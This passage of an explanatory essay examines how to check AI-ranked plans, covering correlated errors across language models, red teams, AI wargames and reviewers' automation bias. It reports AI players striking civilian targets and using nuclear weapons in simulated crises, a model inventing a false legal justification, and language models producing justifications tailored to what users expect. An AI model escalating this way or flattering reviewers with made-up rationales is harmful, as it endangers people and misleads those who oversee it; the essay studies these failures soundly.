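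Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the errors had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply joint failures on only about 127 inputs.

The shared mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem. To check whether three points lie on a line, for instance, more than one student tested for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot 180. The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, so studying in different places had not led the students to think differently. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method's reliability might be lower than the theory predicted, and they warned that one small program might not be typical.

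In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 configurations passed the 200 trial cases. On a million inputs, the programs had 429 joint failures, where 115 were expected. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Of the pairs of programs from different tools in which both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

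Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all possible groups of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and two better programs would usually outvote it. Voting protects well against one bad program but poorly against a mistake that most of the group shares, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

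### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

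Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two, so a buyer who chose them for their independence would have had almost no way of knowing that they shared these errors.

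The results from 2026 point the same way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority of 100 human readers. A standard formula converts the average correlation r between the errors of k judges into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

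With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Unanimity was still useful, because the average judge was right only about 68% of the time.

By the same formula, thirty estimates provide even less independent evidence when the models are small. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models, which makes thirty of their answers equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones, whereas thirty answers from one model would be equivalent to 1.1.

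A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions about Colombian law correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

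Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often the whole group fails together. In the example with the shared source, the errors of any two recommenders have a correlation of 0.44. With that correlation and the same error rates, all three could be wrong together in anywhere from 2.2% to 11.1% of cases. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a few of those problems may have had a wrong answer key, which would look just like a shared failure. Still, the excess fits a common cause that affects every model at once, like the misleading traffic model.

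### Building an ensemble that could disagree

Choosing models from different developers is the obvious precaution, but it does less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the rate at which two models make the same error as:

joint error rate = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and r is the correlation between the errors. Gorbett and colleagues used the internal activity of 15 models to estimate which claims each one represented as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models represented as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activity, that share rose slightly.

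This follows from the formula. If two recommenders are each wrong 20% of the time, the same fall in correlation lowers their joint error rate from about 10% to 8%. Cutting each error rate to 15% while the correlation stays at 0.36 lowers it to 7%. An office should therefore look for accurate recommenders first, and not add a weak one just for variety.

Diversity still helps if someone measures it instead of inferring it from the developers' names. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), ensembles chosen for their measured diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable ones on all ten benchmarks, though the gains were modest, at most 4.3 per 100 answers. The measurement should also use the kind of problem the ensemble will face. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, DeepSeek and GLM were the most alike of the eight models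 on escalation but among the least alike on arms control.

For the flood plans, using different data probably matters more than using recommenders from different developers. If three companies' recommenders all use the same traffic forecast, their agreement on plan A mostly reflects that forecast. The office could give one recommender only the records of past evacuations, which applies source removal to part of the ensemble. That recommender would rank B first, showing the office that the forecast led the other two to rank A first.

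The request is another source that the recommenders share. If the emergency office leaves out a flooded underpass, every recommender will plan without it. The office can have two officials describe the situation separately and give both descriptions to each recommender. This tests the effect of wording and may expose an omission.

To measure how often all the recommenders are wrong on the same case, the office needs cases with known answers. No one knows the best plan for a past flood, but the actual journey times are on record, so those can serve as known answers. The reviewer can also write pairs of plans in which one dominates the other, so that the weights don't matter, and attach a misleading report to some of them.

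It takes many cases to show that the rate of joint failure is small. If three recommenders are never all wrong together in 30 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5% (at 95% confidence), which is almost as high as in the example with the shared source. After 300 cases without a joint failure, the upper limit is about 1%.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require known answers. In separate conversations, the reviewer asks each model whether plan A is faster than plan B and whether plan B is faster than plan A. A model that answers yes to both questions must be wrong at least once. If two models do this, they share an error, and the reviewer can count such cases without finding out which plan is faster. The count is only a minimum, because it misses cases where both models consistently rate the slower plan as faster.

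**Finding where the models disagree.** A list of the models' first choices doesn't show why they chose them. Suppose three models agree about everything except plan A's speed and the criterion weights.

| Recommender | A's speed score | Weights (speed / safety / economy) | A's total | B's total | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 6.9 | 6.3 | A |
| 2 | 9 | 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 6.4 | 6.6 | B |
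| 3 | 7 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | 5.9 | 6.3 | B |

Two of the three recommenders choose B. But two of the three give A a speed score of 9, and two of the three use weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A wins with that score and those weights. Voting on the plans and voting on the scores and weights give opposite results, so the majority for B is weak support for it.

The office can then take the dispute over A's speed score to someone with the road data, and the one over the safety weight to the emergency chief. Even if all three recommenders had used weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, no one would have been responsible for those weights.

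## What can red teams and wargames find that calculation cannot?

The checks described so far start from plans, scores and sources already supplied. They can show that plan A loses its lead if its speed score falls below 7.8, but not that high water might close a lane of the bridge and cause that fall. A person has to think of such problems, and armies have long used red teams and wargames to look for them.

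*Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) distinguishes wargames from red teams. A wargame tests a plan against an opponent who reacts, which reveals weaknesses in carrying it out. A red team tests the assumptions beneath the plan. A plan that relies on a false assumption about, say, an allied army's strength can still do well in a wargame, because the game won't expose the error if its designers share that assumption.

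### The US Army's red team school

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders reviewed their planners' mistakes, which included overestimating the Iraqi security forces and underestimating how far sectarian violence would spread. In 2004 the Army founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies to teach planners to recognise their biases and challenge their assumptions. Within a decade, many of the military's major commands had adopted similar methods.

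Support then faded, and the Army closed the school in 2021 without naming a replacement. Many commands kept "red cells", which imitate the enemy, but gave up the standing teams that questioned their own side's reasoning.

In 2012 and 2013, Gerber served on the red team of US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. The command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team challenged both assumptions. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until the end of 2024.

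According to Gerber, the planners accepted that the red team might be right but struggled to act on it. They had no clear way to write a formal contingency plan without an order, and no incentive to complicate their work. Nobody required them to show the alternatives to the people making the decision.

These cases show clearly why a sound objection can have no effect. They are weaker evidence that red teams are usually right, because Gerber chose them knowing how events turned out. A team that challenged every assumption would also have challenged the two in these cases. To judge the method, someone would have to count the team's false alarms as well as its correct warnings.

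### Attacking plan A

A red team can review a ranking by first listing the assumptions that must hold for the top plan to lead. Plan A leads B by 0.6 points, and speed is the only criterion that favours A, so most of the assumptions concern A's speed score of 9. The team then works out what would happen if each assumption were false.

| Assumption | Effect if it is false | A's total | B's total |
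|---|---|---|---|
| Both lanes of the main bridge stay open | Traffic model's speed score for A falls from 10 to 7 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Residents leave within an hour of the order | Every plan loses 2 points of speed | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Police work without overtime pay | A's economy score falls from 6 to 5 | 6.7 | 6.3 |

Only the bridge assumption changes the ranking, so the team challenges it first. Late departures would harm the town more than overtime pay would, and the office should prepare for them, but they affect A and B equally.

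The traffic model's record comes from dry roads, so it doesn't support the assumption about the bridge. If the chance of losing a lane is p, A's average total is 6.9 − 1.2p, which equals B's 6.3 when p is 0.5. If an engineer who knows the river puts the chance at 30%, A's average is 6.54, and A still leads despite the attack. A cautious office, though, might care more about the bad case than the average.

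Next, someone argues for the runner-up, Plan B, which moves people by bus in two waves because the town has few buses. They telephone a neighbouring town and learn that it could lend ten more. The extra buses would raise B's speed score from 5 to 6.5 and lower its economy score from 7 to 6, for a total of 6.85. They wouldn't help Plan A, which relies on private cars. A now wins only if the chance of losing a lane is below about 4%.

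The team also adds a plan that the system never generated. The office had asked for ways to leave the town, so every plan took people out of it. Plan F would move them to a school on high ground inside the town, without crossing the river. Forbidding use of the bridge produced plan E, but it wouldn't have produced F, because the system would still have looked for a way out of town. If F scores 7 for speed, 7 for safety and 8 for economy, its total is 7.2, the highest so far.

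Those scores shouldn't come from the people who proposed the plan. F would fall behind the improved B if its safety score were 5.8 instead of 7, and the red team has had no reason yet to look for problems with the school.

The team should attack B and F as hard as it attacked A before anyone scores the plans again. Suppose a thorough search for faults lowers any plan's total by one point. If the team searches only A, A's lead of 0.6 becomes a deficit of 0.4, even though searching both plans would have left the order unchanged.

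Assumptions also go out of date. Gerber recommends auditing them every time planners update a plan, and using forecasts to tell when one needs rechecking between updates. The emergency office could record its assumption that both lanes of the bridge stay open, and review the ranking whenever the forecast river level comes within half a metre of the roadway.

### Does the critic have to mean it?

The person arguing for B might really prefer it, or might be a devil's advocate, someone assigned to oppose the group's choice. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared the two. Each participant discussed a compensation case with what appeared to be three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of them agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In the dissent conditions, the third argued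 for a high amount, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The third person's arguments were the same in both cases. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

Participants who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of ways to defend the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then counted and graded the solutions people came up with. Sincere dissent worked better than all three kinds of devil's advocate they tried, including one whose real opinion was known to match the role. In a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending.

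More ideas needn't lead to a better decision, however. Studies of "hidden profiles" measure decisions directly. In a hidden profile, each member of a group knows some facts that the others don't, and the best option becomes visible only when they pool them. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, summarise the earlier results:

| Study | Condition | Groups that chose the best option |
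|---|---|---|
| Stasser and Titus, 1985 | Everyone had all the facts | 83% |
| | Facts divided, members given reasons to agree | 24% |
| | Facts divided, members given reasons to disagree | 12% |
| Brodbeck and others, 2002 | All three members preferred the same option | 0% |
| | One member disagreed with the other two | 5% |
| | All three preferred different options | 50% |

The 1985 study found no benefit from disagreement. The 50% in the later study might be due to having a member who was right, rather than to disagreement itself. The groups had three members and three options, so if each member preferred a different option, one of them must have preferred the best one from the start.

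Schulz-Hardt and colleagues removed this problem by giving 135 groups of three people four job candidates to choose from, so that all three members could disagree and all be wrong. Groups that started out agreeing on a poor candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that disagreed did significantly better even when nobody initially preferred the best candidate, and better still when somebody did. It made no difference whether one member dissented or all three disagreed. Disagreement helped mainly because it led groups to discuss the case more intensively.

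An official who sincerely but wrongly prefers plan C might therefore help the office find out that B is better than A. Even if everyone agrees on A, a devil's advocate is worth having. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a review in which people exposed to one made better judgements than people who were not. They also warn that the benefit of disagreement soon disappears when conflict becomes intense.

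Another method is dialectical inquiry, in which someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared it with devil's advocacy in 25 groups working on a planning task (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*). The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. A red team's main product is a list of assumptions, so devil's advocacy might be the better choice when there is enough time.

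A language model told to argue for plan B is a devil's advocate, whereas a recommender that received only the records of past evacuations and ranked B first without being told to is closer to a sincere dissenter. But these experiments tested people's reactions to other people, so they can't show whether officials would think harder about a machine's disagreement.

### What twenty games can establish

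Unlike a flood, drivers react to a plan, and wargames are best at finding such reactions. In a wargame of plan A, some officials could run the evacuation while others played the drivers. The drivers might hear about a queue at the bridge and turn back through the side streets that the ambulances need. One game is enough to show that this could happen, and the office can then close those streets to cars.

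Ranking plans by how often they win takes many more games. Suppose plan A gets everyone out in time in 12 of 20 games and plan B in 8 of 20. The success rates are 0.6 and 0.4, a gap of 0.20. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is:

standard error = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 20) ≈ 0.15

The 95% range for the true gap runs from about −0.10 to 0.50, so B could still be the better plan. If both plans had a true success rate of 0.5, about 27% of such comparisons would still show a gap of at least four wins. The office would need nearly 100 games with each plan to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 0.6 and 0.4.

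Playing both plans against the same 20 floods, with the same rainfall and the same drivers, can save some effort. A flood that makes one plan fail will often make the other fail too, so part of the chance variation cancels out. If the results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to about 0.11, which is still slightly too large to tell the plans apart.

Human games are rarely run that many times. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory write that most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed lacked adequate measures of statistical significance or enough control games. They see AI players as a solution, since software can play hundreds of games in hours.

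AI seems to speed games up. Small Wars Journal describes a November 2025 exercise in which two AI-assisted groups of 16 officer-students completed nine full turns in under three hours. Teams without AI completed no more than two in the same time. But each turn starts where the last one ended, so nine turns aren't nine independent games.

Repetition also can't remove a bias that is present in every game. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher who leaves a thumb on the scale and weighs the same steak a hundred times, getting a precise but wrong answer. Suppose a simulator overstates plan A's success rate by 0.15. After 20 games, chance adds a typical error of 0.11. After 1,000 games, the chance error is less than 0.02, but the estimate is still about 0.15 too high.

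### AI as critic and opponent

The Pentagon's best-known attempt to automate both roles is Thunderforge, a project of its Defense Innovation Unit. Scale AI leads the work, with Microsoft and Anduril as partners. When the project began, Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Thunderforge would help draft plans and run AI wargames of alternative courses of action.

beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, an excerpt from *IEEE Spectrum*, describes several AI agents that criticise a war plan from the viewpoints of different military domains and point out weaknesses that human planners have missed. US Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these abilities in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. The project's leader, Bryce Goodman, acknowledged that a language model might produce a convincing plan that turns out to send a warship through Australia.

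*Media Monitor* (2026) reports that both Indo-Pacific and European Command were using the technology by October 2026, and that planning teams had completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with results of equal or better quality. It identifies the tester only as "a leading defense research organization", and the figure is also in the title of Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for the company's own e-book. Even if the figure is right, it covers only mission analysis, so it doesn't show whether the agents critique plans well.

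A direct test of the agents would be to hide known faults in a set of plans, then count how many they find and how many sound assumptions they wrongly criticise. Suppose 5 of 100 assumptions are false, and an agent catches 90% of the false ones but also flags 20% of the sound ones. It would produce about 23 or 24 warnings, only four or five of them justified, and busy planners might soon stop reading them.

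*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025. ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model by then, played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform under naval escort anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard.

The institute's prompt gave weights to Russian institutions, the largest to Putin's regime. It also included an escalation penalty, which averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, and the foreign ministry's rose by the same amount if diplomatic protests grew.

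The model produced coherent moves that combined military, economic and diplomatic pressure. It generated a false but plausible legal justification for the platform, and the NATO players had to debate how to answer it. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model responded with armed coast guard ships, a protest at the United Nations and staged video footage. Some players then wanted to press on while others urged restraint. A single game is enough to discover moves and disagreements like these.

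But the attachés and four outside specialists on Russia found many faults in the model. It was more logical and measured than they expected the Kremlin to be, and it never made a direct nuclear threat or took the kind of disproportionate step Russian leaders sometimes take. Wolfe attributes this partly to the escalation penalty, which rewarded caution, and partly to the model's training on a broad range of text. The model also seemed to keep up pressure whatever NATO did, because changes of 0.1 in the weights were too small to alter its behaviour much.

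The prompt left out Russia's military intelligence service as a separate actor, although the specialists consider it important in covert operations. It also didn't require the model to explain why it had chosen one action over another, so the model's explanations mostly described what a move achieved. The model made factual errors as well. It cited a 1974 maritime safety convention as the basis for a "Scientific Safety Zone" that the convention doesn't provide for, and it offered Poland better terms for gas shipments, although Russia doesn't ship gas to Poland.

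Nobody could compare the model's moves with what Russia would have done, so the game measured whether experts found them plausible. A single game also can't show how often the model would behave this way. A planner could reasonably use a model like this as an opponent to find awkward situations, but not to estimate plan A's chance of success against Russia.

In the same month, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway tested AI in several parts of a wargame. *From Strategy to Code* (2025), the centre's announcement, reports that when AI played the whole game alone, it produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. When it worked with people, it explained the rules well but applied them less well. It followed the rules much better in a later test, after the designers rewrote them in a structured format. The announcement gives no error rates, so readers can't tell how large the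 improvement was or whether the remaining errors would matter.

Promises about AI in wargames still go beyond what such measurements have shown. In Losey (2026), *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, a senior Air Force official predicts that AI will transform military wargames in the coming years.

### The weights inside a simulated game

The points in COA-GPT's game score acted as criterion weights. The actions players are allowed to take and the opponent's behaviour can also affect which plan wins a simulated game, although neither looks like a weight.

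*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes 90 simulated crises run with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country each turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of the listed actions were military strikes, and five of the strikes hit civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Average civilian strikes per simulation (95% range) |
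|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two thirds | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) |
| GPT-4o | about one third | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one sixth | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) |

With 30 simulations per model, only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini in the average number of strikes was statistically significant. Drinkall acknowledges that making half the actions violent may have encouraged aggression. But five of the 30 actions were civilian strikes, so a player choosing at random would have made 42 such strikes on average in the 252 choices of each simulation. The models made far fewer, though any deliberate attack on a hospital is serious. The averages show how the models behaved with this menu, and a menu with two strikes and 28 kinds of negotiation might have given very different results.

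The flood simulator also limits the actions people can take. If simulated drivers can only follow the official route or stay at home, none can turn back for a relative, so plan A will never lose a game because drivers turned back.

Drinkall also gave each strike on a civilian or dual-use target an expected number of casualties, averaged from three past events. A hospital counts for 210 and a refugee camp for 86, so a strike on a hospital is scored as nearly two and a half times as bad. Drinkall warns that the figures are rough and suitable only for comparing models.

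One of the measures averages the casualties over all such strikes. A model that bombs only one hospital scores 210. If it also bombs nine bridges, at 5 casualties each, its average falls to (210 + 45) / 10 = 25.5, although it has done more harm. A reviewer who received only the average would miss this, but Drinkall's other measures, which count the strikes and record the worst one, would reveal it.

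League and Dawson had AI players control two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. At first the players set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. They still avoided war after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

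In an earlier study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, by contrast, tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) think the models' training text is a likely cause, because writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. League and Dawson suspect that the cause is the goals the game gives its players.

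League and Dawson acknowledge that their own experiment can't settle this. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Players wrote their moves freely instead of picking from a menu, and in the first two versions they also chose their own goals. League and Dawson propose running one fixed model through one scenario a few hundred times while varying both features. With 400 runs divided equally among the four combinations, the estimated effect of each feature would have a standard error of at most 0.05.

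Until someone does this, a planner who sees an AI opponent escalate can't tell whether the plan or the game caused the escalation. The opponent may not be reacting to the plan at all. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before, presumably because the model was repeating history. Beating such an opponent doesn't show that a plan would work against one that reacts.

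Panda and Reddie go further and argue that games between AI models provide data about the models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They would rather use AI to write scenarios and help human players think through an enemy's possible responses. League and Dawson reply that people will increasingly make such decisions together with AI, so its behaviour is worth studying too. On either view, a reviewer has reason to distrust a ranking that depends only on AI players, unless the real opponent will use the same models in the same way.

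### Testing on another simulator

The danger grows when a system uses the simulator to improve its plans as well as to compare them. Suppose it tries 50 variants of plan A, plays each one 20 times and keeps the best. Even if every variant has a true success rate of 50%, the best will typically succeed in about 15 of its 20 games by luck. Replaying that variant in new games would reveal this, because its success rate would fall back towards 50%.

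Fresh games on the same simulator won't reveal that a plan exploits a mistake in the rules. If simulated cars never break down, the search will favour variants that send every car through one narrow street, and those variants will keep winning. The office should therefore run the finished plans, unchanged, on another simulator with different traffic data and different rules for drivers. If both simulators use the same traffic model, they share its errors, just as several recommenders would.

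Suppose A still ranks first in the original simulator but B ranks first in the other one. The second simulator may be worse, so its result doesn't prove that B is better. But the office can change one rule at a time until both simulators give the same ranking. If the ranking depends on whether drivers can turn back for relatives, the office can check police logs from earlier evacuations to see how many did.

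## Do human reviewers notice a badly founded ranking, and what do they need to see?

People check a ranking only after someone doubts it. A reviewer can go wrong through automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, or through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject its advice even when the advice is reliable.

Overruling a correct system can be deadly. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system on the American warship USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it and shot the airliner down.

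### Too much trust or too little?

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest recent experimental study of soldiers, tested how a close replica of a military targeting decision-support system affected the combat decisions of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Across two experiments, the participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, according to the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* abstract reposted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. This is the opposite of automation bias, the main concern in public debate about military AI.

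If flood officials behave the same way, they will be most suspicious of plans that visibly put people in danger. They would examine Plan A closely because of its safety score of 4, but might examine Plan B much less, even if Plan B's scores came from worse data.

Kahn and colleagues measured both errors in a simpler task. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each one was friendly or hostile from its wings, wing tips and tail. They then received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. About half the advice was wrong. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

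The results below come from the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to work out the right answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer (share of all trials) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right (share of all trials) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated rate of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

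The last row includes only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences such as age and sex. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

The third row probably overstates aversion. Kahn and colleagues conclude from it that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, but the totals seem to include trials where the participant had already given the same answer as the AI. Someone who agreed with correct advice had nothing to change, but would count as having rejected it. Each person had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 702 people would produce about 1,560 easy trials with AI advice, and 236 cadets about 524. The totals in the table are close to those numbers, which suggests that trials with prior agreement were not excluded.

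The evidence that the cadets were better at resisting wrong advice is stronger, though the cause is unclear. They had more training in AI and in military decisions, but they also did better in the practice rounds (77% correct, against 52%) and took the test three years later. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the training was responsible.

Reviewing a plan is also harder than recognising an aircraft. The cadets could compare the wings with a guide, but a reviewer has no reference that shows whether plan A is the best. Reviewing a plan is closer to the difficult rounds, in which one feature was completely hidden. Kahn and colleagues excluded those rounds from their measure of automation bias because participants could not verify the advice.

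The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. A plan reviewer would make the equivalent error by failing to notice that the system never considered a shelter inside the town.

A system's good record can make reviewers less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If the flood recommender does well in every drill, officials may be less likely to catch a bad ranking during a real flood.

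### Do explanations improve decisions or only raise acceptance?

In *Black Box Warfare*, adding explanations to the system made participants less averse to it and led them to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully. This is encouraging, but accepting more recommendations helps only if the recommendations are good.

Explanations can also mislead reviewers. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) warns that language models invent justifications that match what the user expects to hear. It cites research in which such explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that getting people to verify the output independently was the best protection against automation bias. It also found that explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced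 trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

An explanation can improve decisions overall while making reviewers worse at catching bad rankings. Suppose 80 of a recommender's 100 recommendations are sound and 20 are badly founded. Without explanations, reviewers reject half of the bad ones and a tenth of the sound ones. With explanations, they accept more of both kinds.

| | No reviewer | Reviewer without explanations | Reviewer with explanations |
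|---|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations rejected (of 20) | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Sound recommendations accepted (of 80) | 80 | 72 | 78 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 80 | 82 | 84 |

The explanations raise the number of right decisions from 82 to 84, but the reviewers now let through 14 bad recommendations instead of 10. Overall accuracy alone would make this look like a success, so an office testing an explanation should count accepted bad recommendations and rejected good ones separately. The value of the reviewer also depends on how often the machine is wrong. If only 5 of the 100 recommendations were bad, the reviewers without explanations would make about 88 right decisions, fewer than the 95 the office would get by accepting everything.

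Kahn and colleagues told some participants, who were cadets or members of the public, that their adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and told others that it was still being tested. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often after advice from the well-tested adviser, while the label made almost no difference to the public. The label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so it made the cadets more willing to switch without helping them tell good advice from bad. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is a sensible habit when tested systems are usually more accurate. But a supplier could truthfully describe the flood office's traffic model as extensively tested even if every test took place on dry roads.

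The wording of a prediction also affects how easily reviewers can question it. Probasco and colleagues compare a system that reports a 90% chance of an uprising with one that reports that unrest followed in 90% of the cases in which certain signs appeared. With the second wording, readers know where the number comes from and can ask how many cases there were and whether this one is similar. In the flood case, "speed score: 9" gives an official little to question. If the score is described as "based on a 2019 road survey, typically off by 2 points on dry roads", the official has two reasons to call the road agency, because the survey may be out of date and the error figure doesn't cover flooded roads.

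Showing reviewers the criterion weights could fail in the same way as a bad explanation, because 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 look reasonable and an official may accept them without question. The break-even weight is harder to accept that way, because an official who learns that A wins only if speed's weight is above 0.412 has to decide whether it should be. This is a guess about how people would react, but an office could test it by giving half its officials the weights and the other half the break-even values, with some badly founded rankings mixed in.

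### Ranking the plans before seeing the machine's order

Having reviewers rank the plans before they see the machine's order may help them verify it by making them think for themselves, but the West Point experiment shows that answering first doesn't always stop people from following wrong advice. All participants answered before seeing any advice, and members of the public still switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 18% of the trials with wrong advice. Because everyone answered first, the experiment can't show whether the rate would have been higher if they hadn't.

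Answering first might also make people stubborn. Kahn and colleagues note that participants who kept their original answer may have been confident in it rather than distrustful of the adviser. An official who has already told colleagues that B is best may defend B against good evidence for A. An office could test which effect is larger by having half its officials rank the plans before seeing the system's order and half afterwards, then counting the bad recommendations each group accepts and the good ones it rejects.

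Writing down the weights first may be more useful than writing down a favourite plan. Suppose the emergency chief decides in advance on 0.4 for speed, 0.4 for safety and 0.2 for economy. On the system's own scores, B then beats A by 6.6 to 6.4. If the system recommends A, the chief knows that its weights differ from the written ones, and by how much. The chief may still decide that the system is right, but must then change a written number. If several officials write down their weights separately, the office also learns whether they agree before the system's answer has influenced any of them.

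### Speed, Maven and the strike on Minab

Time pressure makes all of this harder, and the largest case so far is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, which combines satellite images, radar signals and other intelligence into one picture. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action for it, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

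O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target, and that mistakes will follow.

Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war, an Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people worked on 1,000 targets for 24 hours straight, each target would get about 29 minutes of one person's time, compared with 48 hours if 2,000 people did the work.

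Staff had examined many of the fixed targets in Iran long before the war, so those aren't the actual review times there. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a target list that the US military built up over decades and that military lawyers scrutinized. Human reviewers would normally recheck each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

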